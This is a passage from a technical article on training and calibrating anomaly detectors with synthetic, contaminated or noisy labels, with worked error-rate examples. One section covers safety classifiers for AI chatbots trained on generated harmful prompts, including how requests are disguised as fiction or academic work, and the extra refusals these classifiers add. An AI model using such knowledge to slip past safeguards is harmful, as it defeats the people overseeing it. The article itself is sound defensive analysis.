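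The same argument gives a way to compare detectors without a single real anomaly. Steinwart and colleagues' measure is

[false-positive rate + ρ × share of the noise accepted as benign] / (1 + ρ)

where ρ is the chosen density limit, m/n above. An operator can compute the false-positive rate on held-out benign data and the other term on fresh noise. The measure rewards a tight boundary around the benign data. Whether real anomalies lie outside that boundary remains an assumption, and so does the purity of the benign data. If 1% of the "benign" cases in the example were the tight cluster of hidden anomalies from the earlier discussion of density estimators, the training data there would be eight times as dense as the noise, and the classifier would learn to accept them.

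With many features, random noise rarely falls near the benign data. Suppose benign data fills the middle half of each of 20 features. Of 100,000 uniform samples, only about four would fall inside a box a fifth wider than the benign region in each feature, so the classifier would learn almost nothing about where that region ends. *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* (2020) also calls classification against uniform noise ineffective in high dimensions, because filling the space takes massive numbers of samples. In the paper's experiments, however, this intuition did not carry over to deep image detectors when the added anomalies were natural photographs.

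### Borrowing real outliers

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) had introduced that approach in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*. They began with networks that already sorted inputs into classes, such as the ten kinds of object in the CIFAR-10 photographs, and took a low top-class probability as the sign of an anomaly. They then continued training with a second term in the loss:

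loss on ordinary examples + λ × cross-entropy between the output on an outlier and equal probabilities for all classes

The outliers thus train the network to assign a probability of 1/K to each of its K classes when an input belongs to none of them. Label smoothing produces the same target at r = 1. Hendrycks and colleagues set λ to 0.5 for images and 1 for text, and they excluded the kinds of anomaly used in the test from both training and tuning.

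On CIFAR-10, training with outliers from a collection of 80 million small web images cut the false-positive rate from 34.9% to 9.5%, at a threshold that catches 95% of anomalies. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the rate fell only from 62.7% to 38.5%. For a classifier of newsgroup posts trained with Wikipedia sentences as outliers, it fell from 42.4% to 4.9% at a threshold that catches 90% of anomalies. The outliers did not have to resemble the anomalies closely. For example, a classifier of house numbers learned to reject emojis after training with natural photographs as outliers.

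These rates are still high for rare events. The tests used one anomaly for every five ordinary images. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the improved CIFAR-10 detector would raise about 100 false alarms for each anomaly it caught, down from about 370.

Hendrycks and colleagues removed all CIFAR images from the outlier collection, so that no outlier was an exact copy of a benign example. They did not filter by subject, so other photographs of cats and trucks probably remained as spurious positives. The soft target makes these errors less harmful because it trains the network towards an uncertain prediction rather than a confident wrong one.

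Outlier exposure also corrected a failure of density estimation. Generative models trained on CIFAR-10 sometimes gave pictures of house numbers a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 pictures. An anomalous image can therefore have a high likelihood, and a detector that relies on likelihood alone will miss it however clean its training data is.

### Mixing known and synthetic anomalies

Many operators have a few real positives, but only of one or two types. Lau, Zhou and colleagues (2025) analyse this problem in *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* and propose supplementing the known anomalies with synthetic ones drawn from uniform noise.

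Their illustration is blood pressure. Suppose healthy patients average 120 with a standard deviation of 10, and the only sick patients in the data average 170 with the same spread. A patient with a reading of 70 is far from both groups but much farther from the sick one. The classifier compares the two densities and concludes, at odds of about 10¹⁶ to 1, that the patient is healthy. Now replace half of the positives with noise spread evenly between 50 and 250. The anomalous density at 70 can no longer fall below half the density of the noise, and the odds become roughly 17,000 to 1 that the patient is abnormal. In general the positives now have the density

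s × density of known anomalies + (1 − s) × density of the noise

where s is the share of known anomalies among the positives. The second term puts a floor under the sum, so the classifier treats a region where benign data is very rare as anomalous even if no known anomaly lies there.

Lau and colleagues also point out that if the benign cases and the known anomalies touch without overlapping, the ideal output jumps from one extreme to the other at the border. No continuous function can follow a jump, so a neural network must be badly wrong somewhere near it. Adding synthetic anomalies on both sides of the border smooths out the jump. With this smoothing and some further conditions, they prove that the classifier's excess error shrinks at the best possible rate, apart from a logarithmic factor, as the smallest of the three samples (benign cases, known anomalies and synthetic anomalies) grows.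 Known anomalies are usually the scarcest, so the guarantee usually stops improving once synthetic anomalies outnumber them. The rate is also slow. With ten features, a moderately smooth posterior and no assumption about how many cases lie near the border, halving the bound takes about 4,000 times as much data.

The experiments covered network attacks, two medical data sets, product photographs and harmful text. Each classifier trained on benign data and one kind of anomaly. Adding as many synthetic anomalies as there were real training examples improved detection in 19 of 24 unknown categories and 5 of 7 known ones. Results on the intrusion data set NSL-KDD, where the known attack was privilege escalation (an intruder gaining extra access rights), show the trade-off in detail. Scores are areas under the precision–recall curve, a measure close to average precision.

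| Synthetic anomalies per real training example | Denial of service (unknown) | Probing (unknown) | Remote access (unknown) | Privilege escalation (known) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.345 | 0.180 | 0.543 | 0.609 |
| 0.001 | 0.744 | 0.651 | 0.598 | 0.513 |
| 1 | 0.793 | 0.649 | 0.609 | 0.486 |
| 5 | 0.801 | 0.649 | 0.633 | 0.431 |
| 20 | 0.763 | 0.503 | 0.553 | 0.298 |
| Random scores | 0.431 | 0.197 | 0.218 | 0.007 |

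Without synthetic anomalies, the classifier did worse than chance on two of the unknown attacks, because it ranked them as more benign than ordinary traffic. Adding one synthetic anomaly per thousand real examples produced most of the improvement. Larger numbers diluted the known attacks among the positives, and at 20 synthetic anomalies per real example the score on privilege escalation had halved. The privilege escalation scores are noisy, however, with a standard deviation of up to 0.16 between runs.

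The benefit also depends on the detector. Synthetic anomalies helped DROCC, a one-class method that already generates its own, in 19 of the 24 unknown categories, but helped DeepSAD, which first trains an autoencoder, in only 9. Lau and colleagues did not contaminate the benign data in any of the experiments and leave that to future work.

### Synthetic positives that land on benign cases

When synthetic anomalies look like benign cases, the harm depends on which benign cases they resemble. Suppose a company trains a detector on 10,000 benign records, 200 of which come from monthly maintenance. It generates synthetic attacks by distorting benign records, and 5% of these attacks look exactly like maintenance. The other 95% are very different from any benign behaviour.

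| Synthetic positives | Those that look like maintenance | Learned posterior for maintenance | Alarms at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 50/250 = 20% | None |
| 4,000 | 200 | 200/400 = 50% | On the threshold |
| 10,000 | 500 | 500/700 = 71% | Every maintenance event |

With as many synthetic positives as benign records, the detector flags all maintenance events, which are 2% of benign events. In a million events with 1,000 attacks, that produces 19,980 false alarms, so precision is below 5% even if the detector catches every attack. Cutting the synthetic positives to 1,000, or keeping them all but giving each a tenth of the weight, removes these false alarms without changing the recipe.

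If the same 500 look-alikes were spread evenly over all the benign records, e0 would be about 5%. A threshold of 50% would then cause no false alarms, but by the threshold formula a threshold of 1% would flag every event.

A test set generated the same way would hide the problem, because one in twenty of its positives would be a maintenance look-alike and flagging it would count as correct. The false alarms show up only when the detector is tested on real benign traffic that includes maintenance.

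Some teams inspect their synthetic anomalies and remove the mislabelled ones. Efe and Temizel (2026), in *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies*, needed pictures of products that break a rule, such as a box with two pushpins in a compartment that should hold one. Given a person's description of each product, a language model proposed 20 ways to break the rules and wrote an editing instruction for each. An image editor then applied one instruction to each benign picture. If the editor doesn't carry out the instruction, a picture of a good product gets the label "anomaly", so the researchers checked the results with a vision-language model and by eye and kept only the valid edits.

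The classifier trained on these pairs reached an AUC of 94.9% on ordinary test images. The detectors CSAD and SALAD, which compare test images with benign ones, reached 97.7% and 96.4%. When some of the test images were darker or zoomed out, CSAD and SALAD fell to 68.1% and 62.3%, while the classifier kept 94.1%. Training on similar changes explains part of the classifier's robustness, but a version trained without them still reached 92.5%. Each edited picture shares its scene and lighting with a benign one, so the classifier cannot use the lighting to tell them apart.

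Inspection works here because a person can count pushpins, but it fails for synthetic network records if a theft and a backup have identical features. An automatic filter that discards every synthetic anomaly close to the benign data prevents this overlap, but it also removes the examples of attackers who imitate normal behaviour. Another way to limit the harm is to use softer targets for synthetic anomalies, as the time-series detector RedLamp does.

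### Synthetic positives that miss the real anomalies

Synthetic anomalies can also be so easy to recognise that the detector learns nothing about real ones. Hendrycks and colleagues made outliers by adding noise to ordinary images, but the classifier quickly memorised the look of the noise and detected new anomalies no better than before. Real photographs from a varied collection worked better than both these noisy images and images that a generative network had produced near the class boundaries.

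Cut-and-paste edits have a similar weakness. Efe and Temizel point out that pasted patches and blended textures are suitable for simulating scratches and stains but rarely break a rule about which parts belong together. A detector trained on them can have a low false-positive rate and score very well on synthetic tests, yet miss nearly every product that lacks a part.

When the generator is built with knowledge of the real anomaly, the gain can be very large. *Robust Synthetic Data-Driven Detection of Living-Off-the-Land Reverse Shells* (2024) covers commands that make a victim's Linux machine connect back to an attacker, using only programs already installed on it. The researchers generated many variants of these commands, mixed them into legitimate ones and trained gradient-boosted decision trees. At a false-positive rate of 0.001%, or about ten false alarms per million benign commands,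 the detector caught 99.94% of the test attacks. Without the generated variants it caught 7.12%. Balancing the classes without generating variants raised this only to 7.75%, so almost all of the gain came from the variety of the added positives rather than their number.

The test attacks were templates that the generator had not altered, so the result gives little evidence about detecting reverse shells built in other ways. The same limit applies to any method based on known attacks, which is why Lau and colleagues add noise generated without assumptions about what anomalies look like.

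### Flipping benign labels to find more positives

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Imbalanced Data with Beneficial Label Noise*, deliberately create spurious positives. When positives are rare, a classifier trained for accuracy places its boundary deep inside the positive region and misses many positives. Flipping some nearby negatives to positive, and never the reverse, pushes the boundary back.

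The method trains a first classifier on the original labels and calculates z for each negative, the number of standard deviations by which its predicted posterior exceeds the average for negatives. It then flips each negative's label with probability

flip rate = max(tanh(z − cut-off), 0)

With a cut-off of 3.5, a negative at z = 4 has a 46% chance of becoming a positive, and a negative below 3.5 stays negative. For tabular data, the cut-off is chosen by cross-validation. A second classifier is then trained on the altered labels.

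At a flip rate of 0.3, the threshold formula shows that the noisy posterior reaches 0.5 when the clean posterior is (0.5 − 0.3)/0.7 = 0.29, so the detector raises alarms for cases it would otherwise have let through. An operator with good posteriors could get the same alarms by lowering the threshold to 0.29. According to Hu and colleagues' theory, the best threshold for F1 is half the best F1 that the classifier can achieve. If the best F1 is 0.4, the threshold should be 0.2.

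Their results on 32 tabular data sets partly support this reading. For small neural networks, flipping gave the best F1 of eight methods on 19 data sets, while training on the original labels did so on 2. By AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, the original labels were best on 13 data sets and flipping on 5. So with flipping, the networks ranked cases about as well as before but separated the classes at a better threshold. Flipping did improve AUC for decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers, perhaps because their estimates of the posterior are cruder. The comparison included six ways of resampling the data but no classifier with a tuned threshold.

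On images, the method needed to change very few labels. Hu and colleagues used a dataset of handwritten digits with 30 examples each of 5, 7 and 9 and 6,000 of every other digit. Flipping 65 labels raised accuracy on a balanced test set from 89.93% to 94.75%. In a version of CIFAR-10 with 5,000 airplanes and 50 trucks, the method relabelled 44 airplanes and 6 cars as trucks, so half of the labelled trucks were spurious. The classifier still found 792 of the 1,000 trucks in the test set, up from 690.

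It also mistook 57 more of the other 9,000 images for trucks. That is a good trade-off in a balanced test, but it gets worse as positives become rarer. With 1,000 trucks among a million images, the same change in error rates would result in 102 more trucks found and about 6,300 more false alarms, or 62 for each extra truck. Hu and colleagues report F1, AUC and the geometric mean of the classifier's accuracies on positives and on negatives, but not precision. Positives made up at least 2% of every tabular data set, so the tests do not cover the lower prevalences at which most alarms would be false.

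Flipping labels also makes the posteriors less reliable. In one set-up, it widened the average gap between the classifier's confidence and its accuracy from 3.7 to 5.2 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and from 5.4 to 9.6 on CIFAR-100. An operator who plans to set thresholds from the posteriors would do better not to flip labels.

### Adding unusual benign cases

Hu and colleagues flip the labels of the negatives that look most like positives. A detector that raises too many false alarms instead needs more of these cases with their benign labels intact.

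Security data tends to lack complicated benign examples. Gelman and Bergeron (2025) explain in *Sophos AI at Black Hat USA ’25*, an account of their conference talk, that benign labels usually go to frequent, simple commands because those are easy to label in bulk. A classifier trained on these labels has no examples of long, complicated commands from honest administrators, so it raises an alarm when one appears.

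Gelman and Bergeron, of the security company Sophos, therefore used anomaly detection to look for benign cases. Each day in January 2025 they collected about 50 million distinct command lines from customers' machines and ran three detectors over them: an isolation forest, a clustering method and PCA. They removed near-duplicates, so that one odd command repeated with small changes would not count many times, and used OpenAI's o3-mini model to label the rest as benign or malicious. They added the ones labelled benign to the training data of a supervised classifier. To reduce computation, another version sampled 4 million command lines a day and described each with numerical features from a pretrained language model.

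| Training data | AUC, incident test | AUC, later traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Labels from several sources | 0.614 | 0.998 |
| The same, with unusual benign commands (full scale) | 0.894 | 0.999 |
| The same, with unusual benign commands (sampled) | 0.806 | 0.999 |
| Labels from simple text rules | 0.707 | 0.999 |
| The same, with unusual benign commands (full scale) | 0.769 | 0.999 |
| The same, with unusual benign commands (sampled) | 0.708 | 1.000 |

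Experts labelled the cases in the incident test, many of which came from real investigations, and the test resembles what deployed classifiers have to judge. The classifier with the more varied labels improves a lot on this test. The classifiers barely improve on traffic from the three weeks after the training period, because they already ranked it nearly perfectly. Gelman and Bergeron say the added data reduces false positives significantly, but they publish only AUCs. Two classifiers with an AUC of 0.894 can have very different false-positive rates at the strict threshold a security team would use.

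This repair can add attacks mislabelled as benign to the training data. The labelled commands are the strangest of the day, and attacks are more common among them than in ordinary traffic. An attack marked benign also ends up in a sparse region, with few truly benign examples nearby to offset it. Sophos analysts checked a full week of labels by hand and found the benign ones almost 100% correct. Even if 99.9% were correct, 100,000 added commands would include 100 attacks.

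In 2026, Sophos' *Three-headed dogs and long tails* extended the method to unusual malicious files. It used one labelling prompt that leaned towards "malicious" and another that leaned towards "benign", and reported high precision for both labels. This probably works because a prompt biased towards "malicious" produces a "benign" label only when the case is clear, and vice versa.

Generated benign cases can also show what triggers a detector's false alarms. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes a generator of simulated company logs that adds several kinds of legitimate work resembling an attack, each with its own label. They include emergency access during an incident, nightly backups, software profilers, and programs nobody has run before. An operator can use the labels to trace each false alarm to a cause. If most come from backups, the operator can add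 more backups as negatives.

### Safety classifiers trained on generated text

Companies that offer AI chatbots use classifiers to catch requests for dangerous help, such as instructions for making weapons. Real examples are rare and sensitive, so developers generate synthetic ones. The label normally comes from the instruction that produced the text. If a language model refuses to write something harmful or writes a milder version, harmless text enters the training data as a positive. The same happens when an image editor fails to make the requested change.

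To train CerBERTus, a classifier of prompts sent to language models, Sophos combined a list of user goals with a list of prompt styles. The goals are harmful, harmless but close to a harmful topic, or entirely ordinary. The styles include asking plainly, as fiction or with an academic excuse. Because harmless requests appear in the suspicious styles too, style alone cannot predict the label. The network predicts harmfulness, goal and style separately. Sophos has given no error rates for it.

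In Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues wrote a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, called a constitution, and had a language model generate prompts and answers for both. They translated and restyled the results for variety, and also trained the classifiers on a fixed set of harmless queries to reduce false alarms. On a sample of Anthropic's real traffic, the classifiers raised the share of conversations refused by 0.38 percentage points. The successor paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), adds linear probes, small classifiers that read the language model's internal activations, and reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on real traffic.

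If one conversation in 10,000 were harmful and the classifiers caught it, the 2025 system would add 38 refusals for every correct one, and its successor about 5. Some of the added refusals may be justified, so the measured refusal rates are upper limits on the false-positive rates. They were measured on real traffic, and a false-positive rate measured on synthetic prompts cannot replace them.

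## Setting the alarm threshold when the reference data is contaminated

Operators use real traffic both to set thresholds and to test them. To set a threshold, they collect a reference set of events that they presume benign and that the detector did not train on, and score each one. They then choose the threshold so that only a fraction α of those events, the target false-positive rate, would raise an alarm. With 100,000 reference events and an α of 0.1%, the threshold is the 100th-highest score.

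Conformal prediction, a branch of statistics, gives this recipe an exact form. For a new event with score s and a reference set of n events, it computes

p = (1 + number of reference events scoring s or higher) / (n + 1)

and raises an alarm when p is at most α. As Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, explain, a benign event then has a chance of at most α of raising an alarm, provided that it and the reference events are independent draws from the same distribution. If no scores tie, the chance is also at least α − 1/(n + 1). Raw scores carry no such meaning. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) points out that the link between a score threshold and its false-alarm rate is usually unclear until the system is in use. And because p depends only on the order of the scores, a rescaling that preserves the order,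 as label smoothing does to ideal posteriors, changes no alarms.

The guarantee needs a reference set without anomalies. Ozbek and colleagues had clean, labelled data for setting their thresholds, but most operators do not.

### Hidden anomalies raise the threshold

Suppose that 1,000 of the 100,000 reference events are hidden anomalies (ε = 1%), and that the detector scores every one of them above every benign event. If the threshold is the 100th-highest score, it is then the score of an anomaly. Only about 10% of new anomalies of the same kind will exceed it, so the detector misses about 90% of them, and none of the 99,000 benign events raises an alarm. A threshold near the top of the benign scores would have caught every anomaly. The operator sees few alarms, nearly all of them genuine, and has no sign that the detector is missing most anomalies.

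The threshold leaves a share α of the whole reference set above it, which gives

α = (1 − ε) × real false-positive rate + ε × share of hidden anomalies above the threshold

The damage therefore depends on how ε compares with α. For the same excellent detector and a target of 0.1%:

| Contamination rate ε | Real false-positive rate | Anomalies missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.05% | 0.05% | 0% |
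| 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.2% | 0% | 50% |
| 1% | 0% | 90% |

Contamination of 1% would matter much less to an operator who tolerated 5% false alarms, because the real false alarm rate would be about 4%.

By the same formula, the real false-positive rate stays below the target α whenever more than a share α of the hidden anomalies score above the threshold. Bashari and colleagues prove a version of this for finite samples. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) lists cases where the protection can fail: an adversary chooses the contamination, the hidden anomalies have low scores, or anomalies also entered the detector's training data. If the reference set is large and separate from the training data, low-scoring anomalies can raise the real rate to at most α/(1 − ε), or 0.101% in the example, which happens when every hidden anomaly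 falls below the threshold.

### Deleting the highest scores lowers the threshold

An operator who suspects contamination might delete the top 1% of scores and then set the threshold so that 0.1% of the remaining events exceed it. If all 100,000 reference events were benign, this removes 1,000 benign events and leaves 99 of the remaining 99,000 above the threshold. In total, 1,099 benign events score above the threshold, so the real false-positive rate is about 1.1%, eleven times the target. In a million events with 1,000 attacks, that means about 11,000 false alarms instead of 1,000. Even if the detector caught every attack, precision would fall from 50% to about 8%.

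*Safe Urban Traffic Control via Uncertainty-Aware Conformal Prediction and World-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a general bound for trimming. If the operator trims a share τ of the scores and at most a share τ′ of the reference set is anomalous, the real false-alarm rate is at most α + τ + τ′, where α is the target rate. The paper sets τ to 2% because anomalies in city traffic rarely exceed that share. With a target of 0.1%, the bound is then at least 2.1%.

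This approach fails even when the operator knows ε exactly, because some of the highest scores belong to unusual benign events. In the example with 1,000 anomalies, if the operator deletes 1,000 events but 300 of them are benign, the real rate is between 0.3% and 0.4%.

Bashari and colleagues tested the alternatives on six image collections, with CIFAR-10 photographs as the benign class and images from other sources as anomalies. The training and reference data had the same contamination rate, and the target false-positive rate was 1%. The results are averages over 100 random splits.

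| Reference set | Real rate at ε = 1% | At ε = 3% | At ε = 5% | Anomalies caught at ε = 5%, relative to no cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1.0 |
| All anomalies removed (ideal) | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.9% | 2.0 |
| Top share ε deleted | 1.7% | 2.7% | 3.6% | 4.2 |
| Top 50 checked, anomalies deleted | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.8% | 1.8 |
| 50 random events checked, benign ones kept | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

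Deleting the top-scoring events caught the most anomalies but produced nine times as many false alarms as no cleaning. Checking the 50 highest-scoring events and deleting only the confirmed anomalies kept the false-alarm rate at or below the target and recovered most of the lost detections. The benign events among the 50 stay in the reference set, which preserves the top of the benign distribution. When 50 random events were checked instead, the detector never raised an alarm, because p can never be smaller than 1/51, or about 2%, which is above the target.

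A fixed budget of checks can still be too small. In the set of 100,000, checking the top 100 events would find 100 anomalies and leave 900, which lowers the share of missed anomalies only from 90% to 80%. A reviewer who worked down the list until 99 benign events had turned up would find the right threshold after about 1,100 checks. Bashari and colleagues prove approximate control of the false-positive rate only for budgets of at most α(n + 1) checks, here 100, but control also held in their experiments with larger budgets.

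### Capping one error rate with noisy labels

A two-class classifier faces the same difficulty when its labelled negatives contain hidden anomalies. Neyman–Pearson classification puts a cap on one error rate and makes the other as low as possible within it. One widely used method, the umbrella algorithm, works with any classifier that produces a score:

1. Split the labelled examples of the class whose errors it must cap into two parts.
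2. Train the classifier on one part together with the other class.
3. Score the held-out part, and treat each score as a possible threshold.
4. Choose the lowest threshold for which the chance of exceeding the cap is at most δ, using the binomial distribution.

The last step makes the method stricter than the quantile recipe, which meets the target only on average. With 100,000 clean benign events, a target of 0.1% and δ = 5%, the method leaves about 83 events above the threshold instead of 100.

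Yao, Rava and colleagues (2021), in *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision*, studied how label noise affects this method. They cap the "type I error", which they define as the chance of misclassifying a case from class 0, the class where errors are more serious. In their medical example, class 0 is the diseased patients, so the cap limits the false-negative rate. In their e-mail test, class 0 is legitimate mail, so it limits false alarms. From here on, class 0 is the benign class.

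They assume class-conditional noise, with a share ε of true positives among the labelled negatives, a share a of true negatives among the labelled positives, and ε + a below 1. A classifier that ignores the noise still respects the cap, because the hidden anomalies push the threshold up, but it misses more positives. Yao and colleagues derive the gap from quantities that an operator can measure on noisy labels:

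real false-positive rate = measured rate − ε/(1 − ε − a) × (share of labelled positives flagged − share of labelled negatives flagged)

Suppose 5% of the labelled negatives are really positives, 5% of the labelled positives are really negatives, and a threshold flags 10% of the labelled negatives and 80% of the labelled positives. The mislabelled positives raise the measured false-positive rate by 0.05/0.90 × 0.70, or 3.9 percentage points, so the real rate is 6.1%. An operator whose false-positive rate is capped at 10% can therefore lower the threshold and catch more positives.

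The correction needs values for ε and a. Yao and colleagues ask domain experts for estimates that err on the low side. A simulation shows why, using 2,000 examples of each labelled class, 5% of them mislabelled, with a cap of 10% and δ = 10%.

| Noise assumed in each labelled class | Runs that broke the cap | Positives missed |
|---|---|---|
| None (noise ignored) | 0% | 26.8% |
| 3% (too low) | 0.5% | 23.0% |
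| 5% (correct) | 8.7% | 20.1% |
| 7% (too high) | 46.2% | 17.4% |

Estimates that were right on average also failed, because about half of them were too high. On real e-mail with the same level of artificial noise, a corrected random forest missed 12.0% of spam and an uncorrected one missed 15.2%.

For rare events, the correction isn't worth making when ε is tiny compared with the cap. In the example of a million events with 1% of the labels flipped, ε is about 0.001%, and a cap of 0.1% gives a real false-positive rate of 0.099%. If labellers instead miss half of the 1,000 positives, ε is 0.05%, and a classifier that catches nearly all the positives will have a real false-positive rate of about half the cap.

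### Estimating the noise from the data

Experts may be unable to supply good bounds on the noise, so *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* estimates it from the noisy data itself. This requires further assumptions, because an analyst could otherwise redefine the positive class to include a few benign cases, adjust the flip rates to match, and account for exactly the same observed data.

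The method removes it with two assumptions. The noise must be class-conditional, and the two classes must be related by

density of positives / density of negatives = exp(c + b · g(x))

where g(x) is a chosen set of features and c and b are constants to estimate. This amounts to assuming that logistic regression on g(x) would be exactly right if the labels were clean. The algorithm first estimates how likely each example is to be truly positive, given its features and its recorded label. It then re-estimates the prevalence, the flip rates and the regression from those probabilities, and repeats both steps until the fit stops improving.

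The following results come from simulations on normally distributed data, with 1,000 examples of each labelled class, a cap of 5%, and 5% of the labels in each class wrong.

| Method | Error rate under the cap | Other class missed |
|---|---|---|
| Noise ignored | 1.1% | 53.4% |
| Yao and colleagues, with loose bounds | 1.0% | 56.7% |
| Yao and colleagues, with the true noise levels | 2.7% | 39.8% |
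| Noise estimated from the data | 5.1% | 27.8% |

The bounds must be fairly tight to be useful, since loose ones did slightly worse than ignoring the noise. Part of the new method's advantage comes from a weaker guarantee. It is designed to bring the error rate to the cap itself, so its true rate exceeds the cap in many runs, by an amount that shrinks as the sample grows. Yao and colleagues' method is designed to stay under the cap in 95% of runs. When the simulated data came from a distribution with heavier tails, which breaks the density assumption, the new method's error rate was 6.2%, and it was still 6.0% with five times as much data. The simulations used caps of 5% and 10%, so they do not show whether the method can hold a rate of 0.1%.

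### Estimating the contamination rate from unlabelled scores

Without labels, an estimate of ε can correct the quantile recipe directly. If the hidden anomalies score higher than the benign events, the right threshold has a share ε + (1 − ε)α of the reference set above it, or 1.099% in the example.

*Transferring the Contamination Factor between Anomaly Detection Domains by Shape Similarity* (Perini, Vercruyssen and Davis, 2022) estimates ε for a new data set from a related one whose ε is known, such as records from another machine of the same type. The method removes the top share ε of the related set's anomaly scores and rescales the rest to run from 0 to 1. It then finds the cut-off in the new data set that makes the scores below it most similar in shape, and takes the share of scores above that cut-off as the estimate. This assumes that benign scores have the same shape in both data sets.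 In 206 pairings of data sets on shop water use, wind-turbine icing and infected household devices, the estimate was off by 6.0 percentage points on average, compared with 7.5 for copying the known rate.

*Estimating the Contamination Factor's Distribution in Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (Perini, Bürkner and Klami, 2022) estimates ε, the share of anomalies in the data, without a related data set. The method scores every case with ten detectors and fits a mixture of bell curves to the scores, assuming that each curve covers only benign cases or only anomalies. It then ranks the curves from most to least anomalous and estimates how many of the top ones cover anomalies. Adding up the weights of those curves gives a probability distribution for ε. By default, the method allows only a 1% chance that the data is clean and a 1% chance that more than 15% of it is anomalous, and its estimate of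 ε never exceeds 25%.

On 22 data sets, the estimate of ε was off by an average of 2.6 percentage points, against 3.3 for the best of 21 alternatives. That is accurate enough to decide whether to flag 5% or 15% of a data set, but much too coarse for a target false-positive rate of 0.1%. If ε is really 1% and the estimate is 3.6%, the corrected recipe gives a false-positive rate of 2.7%. In that case, checking 1,000 random records by hand would usually estimate ε to within about 0.6 points. Manual checks can also count anomalies in dense clusters, which the detectors may miss.

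### How many verified benign cases certify a rate of 0.1%

A set of carefully checked benign cases can also test the threshold itself. If n independent benign cases raise no alarms, the false-positive rate is, with 95% confidence, at most

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Thai and Nguyen (2026), in *How Many Categories Are Enough?*, calculate that certifying rates of 20%, 10% and 5% requires at least 14, 29 and 59 independent cases, respectively. The same calculation gives 299 cases for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%, so a sample of a few hundred cannot certify a rate of 0.1%, however clean it is.

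A detector that only just meets the target will nearly always fail such a test. A larger sample that permits a few alarms gives a good detector a better chance of passing:

| Alarms among the verified cases | Cases needed to certify 0.1% | Chance that a detector with a real rate of 0.05% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% |
| 1 | 4,742 | 31% |
| 2 | 6,294 | 39% |
| 10 | about 17,000 | 76% |

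Verified normal cases can also set the threshold. The conformal method can reach a 0.1% false-positive rate with only 999 of them, by flagging any case that scores higher than all 999. But that guarantee holds only on average across possible reference sets, and any one set of 999 has a 37% chance of giving a threshold whose true rate is above 0.1%. With 2,995 cases the chance drops to 5%, which is why Yao and colleagues' method requires at least that many for a 0.1% cap.

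The cases must be independent and resemble the events that the detector will screen. Thai and Nguyen studied detectors that have to work on new kinds of product, where a hundred photographs of one product count as a single case. They had only three or four kinds of product left for certification in each collection, and could not certify a threshold with any of the 960 configurations they tried. A guarantee also stops holding when conditions change. In one collection, detectors with thresholds set from four normal photographs for a nominal false alarm rate of 20% raised false alarms on 34.1% of normal images once the researchers added random noise to the test images. Similarly, several thousand connections recorded on one server in one afternoon may not be representative of the next month's traffic.

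Reviewers can also bias the sample by leaving out every case they find doubtful. This removes the unusual benign events that cause false alarms, which has the same effect as deleting the highest scores. An operator should draw the sample at random and settle the doubtful cases, even if a few of them take longer than all the rest.

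## What label smoothing does when labels are wrong

When checking every label would cost too much, an operator can use label smoothing to make the classifier rely a little less on each one. Smoothing has a single setting, the rate r. At r = 0.1, it changes the two-class targets from 1 and 0 to 0.95 and 0.05. Developers of image classifiers have used the technique since 2016, mostly to prevent overconfidence on clean data. It is less obvious that smoothing helps when labels are wrong, because on average it changes the loss exactly as extra wrong labels would.

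### Smoothing as random flips

Suppose a network outputs p for an example labelled positive. Its cross-entropy loss is −log p, and it would be −log(1 − p) if the label were negative. Smoothing takes a weighted average of the two:

smoothed loss = (1 − r/2) × (−log p) + (r/2) × (−log(1 − p))

Randomly flipping each hard label with probability r/2 gives the same expected loss as smoothing at rate r. A positive example stays positive with probability 1 − r/2 and turns negative with probability r/2, and smoothing gives the two losses these same weights. With r = 0.1 and p = 0.8, the loss is 0.22 under the original label and 1.61 under the flipped one, so the expected loss with flipping and the smoothed loss are both 0.29. With K classes, smoothing at rate r gives the same expected loss as replacing each label, with probability r, by one drawn uniformly at random from all K.

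If the labels already have a symmetric error rate e, smoothing with parameter r raises the effective rate to e(1 − r) + r/2. For example, smoothing at r = 0.2 makes labels with a 10% error rate behave like labels with an 18% error rate.

This holds for the average loss at a given set of network weights, but the trained networks can still differ. A flipped label stays wrong, and a large network can memorise it, whereas smoothing gives every positive the same target and makes no single example wrong. The operator also knows r exactly and can undo the effect of smoothing on a well-estimated posterior by subtracting r/2 and dividing by 1 − r, while flip rates are usually unknown.

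### Loss correction has the opposite sign

Loss correction tries to cancel the labelling errors. For a symmetric flip rate e, backward correction gives an example labelled positive the loss

corrected loss = [(1 − e) × (−log p) − e × (−log(1 − p))] / (1 − 2e)

At e = 0.1 the two weights are 1.125 and −0.125. A truly positive example is labelled positive 90% of the time and negative 10%. Averaging the corrected loss over those two outcomes gives exactly −log p, the loss under the true label.

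Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2020), in *Does label smoothing mitigate label noise?*, pointed out that label smoothing closely resembles backward correction. Smoothing adds a multiple of the average loss over all classes to the ordinary loss, while backward correction subtracts one. Compared with the ordinary loss, smoothing therefore penalises confident predictions more, and backward correction penalises them less. This suggests that smoothing should make the effects of label noise worse.

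Forward correction adjusts the network's output and leaves the labels unchanged. It converts p into the probability that the recorded label would be positive, (1 − 2e)p + e, and computes the ordinary loss on that. At e = 0.1 the loss on any example is then at most −log 0.1, or about 2.3, which limits the penalty for disagreeing with a wrong label. Backward correction gives one term a negative weight, so the loss on an example labelled positive falls without limit as p approaches 1.

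Both corrections also work with unequal flip rates. The backward version becomes

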